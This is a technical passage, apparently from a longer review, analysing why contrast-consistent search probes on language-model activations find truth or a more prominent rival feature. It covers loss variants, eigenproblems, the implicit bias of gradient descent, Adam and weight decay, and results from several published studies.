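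The confidence loss counteracts this by rewarding large scores. If weights of length 1 give scores of ±1 along one direction and ±3 along another, the confidence loss is 0.072 for the first and 0.002 for the second. Schouten and Bloem looked for this effect by measuring how closely the learned weights aligned with the top principal components under different versions of the loss. They conclude that the confidence loss biases CCS towards directions of high variance. Alignment alone would not show this, because gradient descent changes a probe's scores fastest along high-variance directions whatever the loss, so the comparison between versions is needed.

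These results fit the prominence view, but IMDb is a poor dataset for testing it. The top principal component of the pair differences also reaches 87 per cent there, so a probe that followed variance and one that followed truth would look alike.

### Where truth is not the top component

Three of Schouten and Bloem's other datasets distinguish between the two possibilities. They used activations at the full stop after the answer and measured how accurately each of the first five principal components of the differences predicts truth. The table gives these accuracies as percentages.

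| Dataset | Top component | Most accurate of the five | Median CCS run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | Fourth: 94 | 92 |
| Cities | 51 | Second: 97 | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | Second: 92 | 93 |

Here the top-component method scores close to chance, while CCS finds truth. CCS did not depend on a favourable initialisation, since its accuracy on these datasets barely varied between seeds. On comparisons, three directions varied more than truth, but none of the 30 CCS runs settled on any of them. At the answer itself, truth was the top component on all three datasets, and both methods scored between 94 and 100 per cent.

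This evidence rules out the simple version of the prominence view, in which CCS finds whatever varies most in the pair differences. It is compatible with a narrower version, in which the consistency loss filters out directions that fail to separate most pairs, and prominence influences which of the remaining directions training finds. A direction can vary a great deal in the differences without changing sign cleanly between the two members of a pair, and then no CCS probe on it can reach a low loss. Whether the last word matches Alice's opinion does change sign cleanly, so the narrower version still explains why CCS tracked her opinion on Chinchilla. The top-component method filters less strictly, so its agreement with CCS on easy datasets overstates how reliably it measures prominence among the directions CCS could find.

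### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem propose that a good direction is one along which the pair sums vary little relative to how much the activations vary overall. They call this relative contrast consistency. For a direction w, define two quantities:

Total variance = average of (w·x⁺)² + (w·x⁻)²

Sum variance = average of (w·x⁺ + w·x⁻)²

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the centred activations. If the two scores in every pair are exactly opposite, the sum variance is zero. If they are unrelated, it equals the total variance, and if they are identical, it is twice the total variance. The uninformative direction from the earlier calculation has a tiny sum variance, but its total variance is equally tiny, so it no longer looks good.

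The sum variance can be compared with the total by subtraction or by division, and each comparison leads to an eigenproblem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. Put the centred "Yes" activations in a matrix X⁺ and the "No" activations in a matrix X⁻, with one row per pair. Then form

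T = X⁺ᵀX⁺ + X⁻ᵀX⁻ and C = (X⁺ + X⁻)ᵀ(X⁺ + X⁻).

Apart from division by the number of pairs, wᵀTw is the total variance along w and wᵀCw is the sum variance. The two versions are

Difference version: (C − T)w = λw

Ratio version: Cw = λTw

In both versions, the probe's direction is the solution with the smallest λ. In the difference version, w has length one and λ is the sum variance minus the total variance. In the ratio version, λ is the sum variance divided by the total variance. The calculation has no random start, so it returns the same direction every time. Using pair differences instead of sums and taking the largest λ gives the same directions, because the sum variance and the difference variance add up to twice the total.

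An example with two coordinates shows how the methods can disagree. The first coordinate represents truth and is +1 in true texts and −1 in false ones. The second represents a distractor unrelated to truth and is either +3 or −3 in each text. The distractor has opposite signs in 55 per cent of pairs and the same sign in the rest. The last column shows what happens if all the distractor's values double.

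| | Truth | Distractor | Distractor, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2 | 18 | 72 |
| Sum variance | 0 | 16.2 | 64.8 |
| Difference variance | 4 | 19.8 | 79.2 |
| Sum minus total | −2 | −1.8 | −7.2 |
| Sum divided by total | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The top-component method picks the distractor, because 19.8 is larger than 4. The difference version narrowly picks truth, and the ratio version does so by a wide margin. The CCS loss also favours truth, because a probe that reads only truth can bring its symmetric loss close to zero, while one that reads only the distractor cannot get below about 0.16 at any weight. When the distractor doubles, the difference version switches to it, but the ratio version still picks truth.

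On the three datasets where the top-component method failed at the full stop, the difference version scored 93, 99 and 93 per cent and the ratio version 94, 99 and 93. Across all nine datasets and both token positions, both versions came within 4 points of the median CCS run, except for the ratio version at the answer token of SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. There the ratio version scored 73 per cent, compared with 82 for the difference version and 86 for the median CCS run. Where CCS's accuracy varied widely between seeds, both versions scored between its lowest and highest results.

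Similar accuracy on easy datasets is weak evidence that the methods look for the same thing. The full-stop results are more informative because the two methods found different directions. The difference variance equals the total variance plus the amount by which the total exceeds the sum variance. The top component has the largest difference variance, while the difference version maximises only the excess of the total variance over the sum variance. The top component must therefore have had a larger difference variance because its total variance was larger, not because its scores were more strongly opposed. The distractor in the example shows the same pattern.

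### What rescaling changes

The ratio version gives the same answers however the activations are scaled. If one coordinate becomes ten times as large, dividing its weight by ten leaves every score unchanged, and so leaves the sum variance and the total variance unchanged. The direction that had the lowest ratio therefore still has it after its weight is adjusted this way. The same argument holds for any invertible linear change of coordinates.

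The CCS loss has the same property. Rescaling the coordinates does not change which lists of scores a linear probe can produce, so the same labellings can reach or approach the lowest loss. However, it does change the path of gradient descent. Multiplying a coordinate by k multiplies both the gradient for its weight and the weight's effect on the score by k, so the coordinate's contribution to the score changes k² times as fast.

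In the earlier two-feature example where the probe tracked truth, truth contributed 0.6 at the start and the rival feature 0.5. If the rival's size doubles, its contribution becomes 1.0, and the same starting weights lead the probe to the rival instead. Both labellings could approach zero loss before and after the change, so the effect of scale is implicit bias in the strict sense, and analysing the loss alone would not reveal it.

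Burns and colleagues normalised the scale of the activations but said this wasn't essential for CCS to work. That may be true where no other feature competes seriously with truth. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that, on film reviews with Alice's stated opinion, normalising the mean and variance within clusters raised CCS's accuracy on Mistral 7B from 56 to 77 per cent. The accuracy of the top-component method rose only from 68 to 69. Normalising within clusters removes features as well as changing their scale, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from scale, but it does show that the two methods can respond very differently to the same change in the activations.

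Ignoring scale altogether causes a problem when there are far fewer pairs than dimensions. A linear probe can then usually produce any list of scores that centring allows, including every list in which the "No" score is exactly the negative of its partner. Each of these lists has a ratio of zero, so the ratio version cannot distinguish truth from random labels, which is the same problem as in Theorem 1. It needs more data than dimensions, or a step that discards directions with little variance. Variance carries some information that consistency does not, because a feature that the model represents regularly across questions will usually vary more than an accidental pattern in the training set.

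### Evidence that variance helps

A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, obtained results that favour variance more strongly. Its method, VINC-S, gives separate weights to the two parts of the identity at the start of this section: the variance of the scores, E[X²] + E[Y²], and the term −2E[XY], which is large when the two scores are strongly opposed. Equal weights give the top-component method, and using only the second term gives the difference version of relative consistency. VINC-S can also reward a probe for giving paraphrases similar scores, and can use labels.

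EleutherAI tested many combinations of loss terms on the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, training probes on Alice's contexts and testing them on harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, with a standard template around the varied wordings, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the top-component method. All of the best settings included the variance term and left out the negation-consistency term, which rewards opposed scores. EleutherAI concluded that variance was important and that the negation-consistency term was harmful.

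These differences are all small, and the team called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful. The probes also read activations at a token position that the models' special training had not covered. Almost every setting that gave the variance term full weight did well at the earliest layer where a probe works nearly as well as at its best layer. Still, the result is evidence against relative consistency being a better guide to truth in general. In the quirky models, opposed scores seem to have led the search away from the truth that transfers to Bob's contexts, whereas at the full stop in Llama-2-7b they led it towards truth.

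### The balance that CCS strikes

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already tried to measure how CCS balances sums against differences. They pointed out that a probe can separate the two members of a pair only if their scores do not both fall on the same flat part of the sigmoid. If the midpoint of a pair lies far from zero, both probabilities end up near 1 or both near 0, even when the scores differ a lot. CCS should therefore look for large differences and small sums. Their midpoint-displacement loss expresses this directly:

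L = λ × sum variance − (1 − λ) × difference variance,

for weights of length one. Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, not an eigenvalue. At λ = 0, minimising L gives the top-component method. At λ = ½, L equals the sum variance minus the total variance, so it gives the difference version of Schouten and Bloem's method, which came two years later. In the example with truth and the distractor, the choice changes from the distractor to truth at λ ≈ 0.49.

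Fry and colleagues used five datasets and three models, treating the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA separately. For each combination they chose λ twice, once to make the probe's direction as similar as possible to those of 20 CCS probes and once to maximise accuracy on the training questions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Cosine similarity to CCS probes |
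|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen to match CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| Top-component method | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Supervised probe | 86.7% | 0.36 |

The value of λ that best matched CCS was at least 0.9 in every case. The final search began at 0.9 because preliminary searches had always ended above it. A similarity of 0.63 is high, given that CCS probes reached a similarity of only 0.78 with one another. In this sense, CCS puts much more weight on small sums than the top-component method does.

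Cosine similarity compares weights, however, and different weights can produce the same answers. On IMDb reviews with UnifiedQA's encoder, CCS and the top-component method had a similarity of only 0.29, yet each was right on 92 per cent of questions, so they disagreed on at most 16 per cent.

Results for single datasets show more clearly that the balance matters. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, CCS reached 98 per cent and the top-component method 87 with activations from UnifiedQA's decoder. With activations from the encoder, CCS fell to 52 per cent and the top-component method to 78. The CCS probes on the encoder had an average similarity of 0.81, so they had mostly found much the same direction, which was unrelated to truth. The midpoint-displacement loss reproduced both encoder results, scoring 52 per cent when λ was set to match CCS (about 0.98) and 78 per cent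 at λ = 0. Here the emphasis on small sums appears to have led CCS away from a truth direction that plain variance would have found.

The best balance also differed widely between cases. λ = 0 gave the best training accuracy in five of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations, and a value above 0.7 in twelve. Choosing λ in this way requires labels, so the 4.5-point gain over CCS does not come from a fair comparison between unsupervised methods. Fry and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples, or statistics of the data, might be enough to choose λ, but they tested neither idea.

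## Whether the theorems on gradient descent apply to this loss

The direction a CCS probe learns depends on both the loss and how training lowers it. For linear models trained on given labels, theorems describe the outcome of training exactly. These theorems apply only in part to CCS, because they assume fixed labels, whereas a CCS probe's labelling forms during training. If they applied fully, we might be able to use them to predict from the activations which probe training will find.

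### What training with labels leads to

Gradient descent on a linear model with a squared-error loss, as in the earlier example with two weights, ends at the solution nearest to where it started. Classifiers more often use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is an example's score multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Like the CCS loss, it approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so there is no nearest solution.

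The direction of the weights still converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it approaches the direction with the largest margin, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example. The result holds from any starting point if some direction classifies every training example correctly and the steps are small enough. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the updates move the boundary away from them.

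Two examples are enough to see this. Both have the label +1, and their activations are (3, 0) and (0, 1), so their scores are 3w₁ and w₂. The margin is largest when the two scores are equal, which requires w₂ to be three times w₁. Replacing the logistic loss with e^(−z), which behaves the same way for large scores, gives an exact solution for gradient flow from zero weights:

w₁ = ⅓ ln(1 + 9t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t),

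where t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate).

| Training time | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ divided by w₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 1.59 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 6.91 | 2.28 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 5.34 | 13.8 | 2.59 | 0.000001 |
| 1 trillion | 9.94 | 27.6 | 2.78 | 10⁻¹² |

The loss soon becomes negligible, but the ratio is still well short of 3 after a trillion units of time. Soudry and colleagues prove more generally that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t for almost all datasets. A thousand steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 amount to a training time of 10, at which point the ratio in the example is about half its final value. Stopping early need not hurt accuracy, though. Vardi cites a proof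 by Shamir that most training examples get a sufficiently large margin long before the direction converges.

Soudry and colleagues also show that the loss on held-out examples can keep rising while accuracy improves, because larger weights raise the probability assigned to the wrong answer on examples that are still misclassified. A similar effect could explain why Roger's CCS probes had a high loss on unseen questions but mostly gave the right answers. As the weights grow, the original loss on a new pair whose members both fall on the same side of the boundary approaches 1 or 2, even if the true member has the higher score.

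### Adam and the largest coordinate

This theorem does not apply to AdamW, which both main CCS recipes use. Soudry and colleagues trained a classifier with Adam on a small two-dimensional dataset for two million epochs, and the classifier did not converge to the maximum-margin direction that gradient descent approached.

Gradient descent and Adam already differ on a single example with label +1 and activations (3, 1). Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the activations, so the weights grow along (3, 1), the direction with the highest score for weights of a given length. Adam rescales the steps, so both weights grow equally, along (1, 1). That direction has the highest score when we limit the largest single weight instead of the length.

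Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved a general version for full-batch Adam, which uses all the training data in every step. If the learning rate shrinks suitably over time, Adam maximises the margin measured after scaling the weights so that the largest absolute weight, rather than the length of the weight vector, is one. The gap between Adam's margin and the maximum can shrink roughly as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps, which is much faster than for gradient descent. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extends the analysis to more than two classes.

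Wang and colleagues had earlier proved that Adam ends at the same Euclidean maximum margin as gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues explain that their own result differs because they left out the small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that Adam adds to the number it divides by, while Wang and colleagues included it. Once the slopes have shrunk far below this constant, the division no longer evens out the steps, and Adam behaves like gradient descent.

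*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results. With a small constant ε and shrinking step sizes, full-batch Adam first comes close to the best largest-coordinate margin, and it still has nearly that margin when its updates start to resemble those of gradient descent. Reaching a given Euclidean margin above what such a classifier already has takes far longer. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the number of steps before the updates start to resemble those of gradient descent grows as the square of log(1/ε), while the number needed to reach the Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. The largest-coordinate result is therefore probably the better guide for runs as short as those of CCS.

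The result for Adam also depends on full batches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, constructed datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin when it uses one example per step, while full-batch Adam reaches the largest-coordinate maximum margin. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, one-example Adam ended in a direction that matched neither maximum but was closer to the Euclidean one. Farquhar and colleagues used all their data in every step, so the full-batch theorems are the ones relevant to their runs.

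### When the answers stop changing

All these theorems assume fixed labels, so they do not cover the part of CCS training in which the probe's answers can still change. The loss limits how long that part can last.

A probe's answer to a question changes only when the two members of the pair have equal probabilities. Such a pair has a loss of at least 0.2 under either version of the loss, the same minimum as for a constant probe. If the mean loss over n pairs falls below 1/(5n), the losses add up to less than 0.2, and because none of them is negative, each is below 0.2. As long as the mean loss does not rise again, no pair can reach equal probabilities, so the probe's answers stay the same.

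At a slightly lower loss, every text must also stay on its side of the decision boundary. To cross it, a text's probability would have to pass through ½. Let q be the probability of the other text in its pair.

- If q is at most ½, the pair's loss is (q − ½)² + q², which is smallest at q = ¼, where it equals 1/8.
- If q is above ½, the original loss is at least ¼. The symmetric loss is again at least 1/8, by the same calculation with 1 − q in place of q.

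A pair has a loss of at least 1/8 if either text is on the boundary or both are on the same side. So once the mean loss is below 1/(8n), the two texts in every pair are on opposite sides, and no text can cross the boundary without the loss rising first.

For 600 pairs, the labelling is fixed once the mean loss falls to about 0.00033, and the side of every text is fixed once it falls to about 0.00021. If the two texts in every pair had scores of t and −t, the probe would reach these losses at t ≈ 4.0 and t ≈ 4.2. Most answers probably settle at a much higher loss. At a mean loss of 0.01, the 600 losses add up to 6, so at most 30 pairs can be at the switching point at once.

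Lock-in is exact for gradient flow, where the loss falls continuously, but AdamW can jump over the barrier. With 4,096 coordinates of standard deviation 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one early step typically changes a score by about 0.6 if the changes in different coordinates are unrelated, and by about 33 if they all move it the same way. The first few steps can therefore change many answers at once, so lock-in is only a rough guide to the published runs.

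Even so, the margin theorems cannot explain why a probe tracks truth instead of a rival feature. They describe which direction training approaches once the answers are fixed, and by then the probe already tracks one or the other. In the earlier model with two features, the starting weights determined every answer before the first training step.

### The direction within a labelling

After lock-in, the probe's own classifications act as labels. Soudry and colleagues' theorem then applies if the probe has no bias and the centred activations of the two members of each pair are exact opposites. Under these conditions, each pair's loss is σ(−z)², where z is the score of the member that the probe classifies as true.

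That loss decreases as z grows and has the exponential tail that the theorem requires. It is not convex, but Soudry and colleagues do not assume that it is. They do assume that the loss keeps a slope for badly misclassified examples, where σ(−z)² flattens out, but there are no such examples after lock-in. With small enough steps, gradient descent therefore approaches the maximum-margin direction of whichever labelling has locked in. In the two-feature model, that direction reads only truth or only the rival.

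In real data the two members are not exact opposites. Let a be the score of the member on the positive side and −b the score of the other, so that a and b are both positive. When both are large, the two probabilities are close to 1 − e^(−a) and e^(−b), and the original CCS loss is approximately

(e^(−b) − e^(−a))² + e^(−2b) = 2e^(−2b) − 2e^(−a−b) + e^(−2a).

This loss can rise when a text moves further onto its correct side, whereas a loss with given labels always falls. With b = 3, increasing a from 3 to 5 raises the loss from about 0.0025 to 0.0043, because the two probabilities no longer add up to one. For a fixed a, the loss is lowest when b is larger than a by ln 2 (about 0.69). The symmetric loss has the same property, except that either a or b can be the larger one.

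As a result, training can miss the maximum margin permanently, even with the labelling fixed. Suppose there are two questions with these centred activations:

| | "Yes" text | "No" text |
|---|---|---|
| Question with the answer "Yes" | (3, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Question with the answer "No" | (−3, −3) | (1, 0) |

With weights θ₁ and θ₂ and no bias, the correct labelling gives each "Yes" text a score of size 3θ₁ + 3θ₂ and each "No" text a score of size θ₁. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), with a margin of 1. If gradient flow on the symmetric loss starts from the weights (0.3, 0), which already point in that direction, the weights turn away from it and approach the direction (3, −2), where all four texts are equally far from the boundary and the margin is 0.83.

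This happens because the "Yes" scores are three times as large as the "No" scores along (1, 0), and the consistency loss penalises the mismatch. Making θ₂ negative reduces it. Let g be the gap between the two sizes, and write r = e^(−g). For large weights, the gap stops changing when

30r² − 17r + 2 = 0,

so r is 0.4 or 1/6, and the gap is 0.92 or 1.79. The smaller gap is stable. Both sizes keep growing while the gap stays near 0.92, so their ratio approaches one. If the gap starts well above 1.79, as it does from the weights (3, 0), it grows without limit and the direction returns to (1, 0). The limit therefore depends on the starting weights, which the theorem for given labels rules out. The original loss also leads from (0.3, 0) to (3, −2).

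It is unclear how often real activations behave like this, but researchers can check a trained probe directly. They would take the probe's answers as labels and use a support vector machine to compute the largest possible margin. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (Dohmatob, 2020) proves that, whatever the training method, the shortfall between the probe's margin and this maximum limits how far the probe's direction can be from the maximum-margin direction. If the shortfall is 1 per cent, the two directions, scaled to length one, are at most 0.2 apart, an angle of less than 12 degrees.

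Even where the theorem applies, a run of 1,000 steps may stop far from its limit. Vardi describes a class of linear networks in which the starting weights strongly affect the result if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁰. A linear probe can also keep part of its random start. With 600 pairs from one prompt in 4,096 dimensions, the activations span at most 1,198 directions. Plain gradient descent never changes the part of the weights outside those directions, which has length about 0.84 if the random start had length one. That part has no effect on the training questions, but it adds noise to the scores of new ones until the learnt part is much larger. AdamW rescales every coordinate separately, so it can change this part too.

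### What weight decay changes

Weight decay can break ties between labellings that the CCS loss alone ranks equally. For training with given labels, Soudry and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and colleagues that, as an explicit penalty on the length of the weights shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty approach the maximum-margin direction. The same reasoning works for CCS, except that the minimum is over all labellings as well as all directions.

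To see why, let s be the smaller of a and b for a pair whose members lie on opposite sides. Under either version of the loss, the pair's loss lies between e^(−2s)/8 and 2e^(−2s). For weights of length R, the mean loss is therefore at most 2e^(−2Rγ) along a direction with margin γ, and at least e^(−2Rγ′)/(8n) along a direction with a smaller margin γ′. With n = 600 pairs and margins of 1 and 0.9, the larger margin is certain to give the lower loss once R exceeds 46. As the penalty shrinks, the best length grows without limit, so the best probe approaches the largest margin available under any labelling.

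Finding that labelling is called maximum-margin clustering, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2004. For ordinary unlabelled points, the method needs a rule against putting everything in one class, since a boundary far away from all the points would have an enormous margin. In CCS, the members of each contrast pair must lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so the points can't all be in one class.

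This result supports the prominence view more than the view that training finds truth. In the two-feature model, the largest margin for each labelling equals the size of the feature that labelling follows, so with a very small penalty the best probe tracks the larger feature.

But training may not find the best probe. In that model, the starting weights can lead training to the rival even when truth is twice as large, and weight decay does not prevent this. Plain decay shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so it does not affect their ratio, and the loss keeps shifting it towards the rival.

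The kind of weight decay matters too. For plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights at every step is equivalent to adding a penalty on their squared length, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) explains. For full-batch AdamW without the small constant in its denominator, by contrast, Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if the weights converge, they satisfy the standard first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the decay setting.

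The theorem allows losses that are not convex, but it requires a continuous slope. The original CCS loss has a kink where the two probabilities are equal, and the symmetric loss also has a kink where they add up to one. The theorem also assumes that the weights converge, and *Cautious Weight Decay* says its method of analysis cannot establish this.

If AdamW did find the best probe within these limits, a small λ would favour the labelling with the largest margin by the largest-coordinate measure. Using this measure instead of the Euclidean one can reverse the choice between truth and a rival. In the earlier example, with truth spread over 20 coordinates and a rival of ±5 on one, the rival has the larger Euclidean margin, 5 against 4.5, but truth has the larger margin by the largest-coordinate measure, 20 against 5.

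The published runs are too short to reach this limit. With the decay setting of 0.01 that Roger reports, each weight could eventually reach a size of 100. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight that starts near zero and always moves in the same direction reaches about 9.5 after 1,000 steps and would need about 30,000 steps to reach 95. A weight that the loss does not affect shrinks by only 10 per cent in 1,000 steps. If Roger used these settings throughout, it is surprising that removing the decay made the loss on unseen questions so much worse.

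### Testing the optimiser

The two main sets of CCS experiments, by Burns and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues, both used AdamW, so they cannot show how much the optimiser matters.

Researchers could test this directly by training probes with plain gradient descent and with AdamW on the same activations, from the same starting weights, and comparing their answers. They could then rotate the activations and the starting weights together and train again. Rotation leaves every initial score and every Euclidean margin unchanged, so plain gradient descent would give the same answers. AdamW's answers could change, because rotation can concentrate a feature on one coordinate or spread it over many. If they did, the choice between truth and a rival would depend partly on how the language model's features are spread across coordinates.

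## Whether the true probe can be picked out without labels

A user of CCS does not have to accept the probe from a single training run. They could train many probes and choose among them, calculate a probe without gradient descent, change the activations before training, or add further conditions that truth should satisfy. Researchers have tried each of these methods without labels, and each could in principle find the true probe when a single run of gradient descent does not.

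### Keeping the run with the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues trained ten probes from random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. Once a probe's answers have settled, its loss depends mainly on the size of its scores. For weights of length R along a direction with margin γ, the loss falls roughly as e^(−2Rγ). At R = 5, a margin of 1.0 gives a loss of about 0.000045 and a margin of 0.8 gives about 0.00034, more than seven times as much. Among probes of equal length, choosing the lowest loss means choosing the largest margin, which in the two-feature model is the size of the feature.

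Real runs are matched by training time rather than by weight length, but the larger feature still ends with the lower loss. In the two-feature model, gradient flow for a time t brings the loss to about 1/(4A²t) for a feature of size A, so a rival feature three times as large as truth ends with about a ninth of the loss. The gap is wider with AdamW, because its steps stay large as the gradients shrink and the weights of different runs grow to similar lengths. At a weight of 3, a feature of size 1 has a loss of 0.002 and a feature of size 3 has a loss of 0.00000002.

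The table applies the rule to ten runs in that model, using the odds of finding truth from a random start.

| Size of truth to size of rival | One run finds truth | At least one of ten finds truth | Lowest-loss run tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20% | 90% | Almost never |
| 1 to 2 | 30% | 97% | Almost never |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | Almost always | Almost always |
| 3 to 1 | 80% | Almost always | Almost always |

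In the first row, ten restarts usually find truth, but the rule then discards it. The rule keeps truth only if all ten runs find it, and the chance of that is about one in 8 million. Picking a run at random would select truth more often. When truth is the larger feature, the rule raises the chance of selecting it from 80 per cent to near certainty. Restarts therefore remove the influence of the starting weights, and CCS follows whichever feature is more prominent.

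Two changes would improve the rule. Comparing losses on held-out questions would eliminate probes that only fit peculiarities of the training questions. Scaling every probe so that its scores have the same average size would remove the bias towards large features. But in the two-feature model, truth and the rival would then have exactly the same loss, so the rule could not be used to choose between them.

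Burns and colleagues also used the loss to decide where to read activations. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, they took whichever generally gave the lower loss, which for UnifiedQA was the encoder. That choice helped when they put absurd answers in the prompt, but it would have hurt on BoolQ, where Fry and colleagues later found CCS accurate only on the decoder. (UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on BoolQ, so the correct answer may have been unusually prominent near its output.)

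### Low loss without truth

An experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, shows how badly a low loss can mislead. They used LLaMA 30b, an openly available model, and paired simple statements about science and companies with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The table gives the results for three layers, with the probe's average output for each kind of statement.

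| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

A probe that gave every pair the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 would have a loss of about 0.003. In the first two layers, the probes had mostly learnt to detect negation. About half of the negated statements and half of the non-negated ones were true, so a probe for truth would have averaged about 0.5 on both. In the third layer, the probe had learnt something else unrelated to truth.

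Centring would largely have prevented the first result if the probes had been linear. The probes in the table were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units, and a network can exploit differences that remain after centring. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 1, 1 and −2 in plain statements and −1, −1 and 2 in negated ones. Both sets have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, but a network can separate them perfectly by giving high outputs for 1 and −2 and low outputs for −1 and 2, which no linear probe can do. Levinstein and Herrmann say other settings gave similar outcomes, but the published figures are better evidence about the CCS loss than about linear probes.

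It is also unclear how well truth could be read from these activations. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised networks on plain statements about other topics and tested them on negated scientific facts. The networks scored 37 to 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the plain versions of the same facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60 per cent. They do not report a supervised probe trained on the CCS pairs, so CCS may have missed information about truth, or the activations may have contained little of it.

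Their broader argument does not depend on the experiment. They argue that conditions of logical coherence cannot isolate truth, because other properties also meet those conditions. Their example is "true and commonly believed". The probability that a statement is both, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one.

The identity is correct, but it does not describe a CCS pair, because the second text negates the statement, not the property "true and commonly believed". A true statement that few people believe does not have this property, and neither does its negation, which is false. A confident probe for the property would output 0 for both texts and have a loss of 1 on that pair. If 5 per cent of questions were like this, its mean loss would be about 0.05, far above that of a good truth probe.

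Consistency therefore rules out some mixtures of truth and another property, as long as the data contain questions on which the two differ. It does not rule out "most people believe this", since most people with an opinion on a clear question accept one answer and reject the other. Levinstein and Herrmann also mention this property, and it is a better example for their case.

### Listing the candidates

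Schouten and Bloem derived eigenproblems from relative contrast consistency. Solving these removes the variation between seeds and ranks the directions by eigenvalue. A user still needs a rule for choosing a direction, and the obvious rule is to take the first.

Schouten and Bloem propose using the eigenvalues to check that choice. If the contrast pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should stand out clearly from the rest. It did for Amazon reviews, but two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, and the values were more evenly spread for SNLI.

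On COPA, where the first direction separated bad events from good ones, the second predicted the correct answer with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 68 per cent of the best of 30 CCS runs. Truth was therefore available to a linear probe, one place down the list. The principal components of the pair differences show something similar. At the answer token, the second component reached 71 per cent on COPA and 68 per cent on RTE, another dataset about whether one text implies another, while the first was close to chance on both. On SNLI, the first and third components tied at 77 per cent. (Looking for the best component with labels in hand inflates such figures a little.)

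This diagnosis is useful, but it detects competition between features, not the absence of truth. Suppose truth and a random opinion in the prompt are perfectly contrastive features at right angles, with sizes 1 and 10. In the difference version of the eigenproblem, their eigenvalues have sizes 2 and 200, so the larger eigenvalue stands out clearly even though it belongs to the opinion.

The list also need not contain truth as a separate entry. Suppose truth and popular belief both have size 1, lie at right angles and agree on 90 per cent of questions. The difference version then returns two mixtures. One is the sum of the two features, which cancel on the questions where they disagree, so noise determines the answer there. The other is their difference, which responds only to those questions. A user would have to add the two directions to recover truth, but couldn't learn this from the eigenvalues.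 The ratio version is even less definite, because all combinations of two perfectly contrastive features have a ratio of zero.

A method from the original CCS paper does better on mixtures. Burns and colleagues pointed out that variance is a questionable guide to importance, because a network could scale a direction up or down and compensate in later layers without changing its behaviour. Their bimodal salience search therefore looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight clusters. It splits the differences at zero and minimises

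(variance on the positive side + variance on the negative side) / total variance.

This ratio does not depend on how large a feature is. In the example with popular belief, the first mixture has a ratio of about 0.17, while truth alone and popular belief alone each have a ratio of zero. So the search could separate the two features but not rank them. If noise were added, it would favour whichever feature was larger relative to the noise along its direction. In the 2022 experiments, the search did about as well as the top-component method.

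Schouten and Bloem also used their method to find several features deliberately. For each city in a set, they wrote four statements, saying that the city is or is not in its actual country, and that it is or is not in a wrong one. They then looked for directions along which the sum of the four activations varies little. In Llama-2-7b, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether the underlying affirmative claim was true, ignoring any "not", and the third separated statements with "not" from those without it. All three are legitimate features of the data, and Schouten and Bloem could tell what each one represented because they had built the dataset with known answers.

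### Removing the rival before training

If a known kind of feature tends to distract CCS, a researcher can try to remove it from the activations first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* does this in four steps:

1. Run both texts of each pair through the model and average their activations, which gives the pair's midpoint.
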